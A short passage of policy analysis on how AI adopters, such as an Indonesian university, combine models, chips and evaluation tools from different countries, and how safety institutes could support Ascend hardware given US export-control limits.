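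Adopters may not take all their models, hardware and tools from one country. An Indonesian university, for example, could run a Chinese model on an old NVIDIA GPU and test it with Inspect. Another Lawfare article argues that countries hedge deliberately and that no single nation's models will win outright, although a strong position becomes more valuable over time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) advises policymakers to examine how people actually deploy Chinese models before acting.

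That university would have a harder time if its only modern accelerator were an Ascend, because it would need somebody who has set up Ascend's software before. A safety institute could help by offering remote access to a tested Ascend machine or including the chip in its training courses. WAICO could do this fairly cheaply, but an American institute would first have to ask its lawyers about General Prohibition 10.
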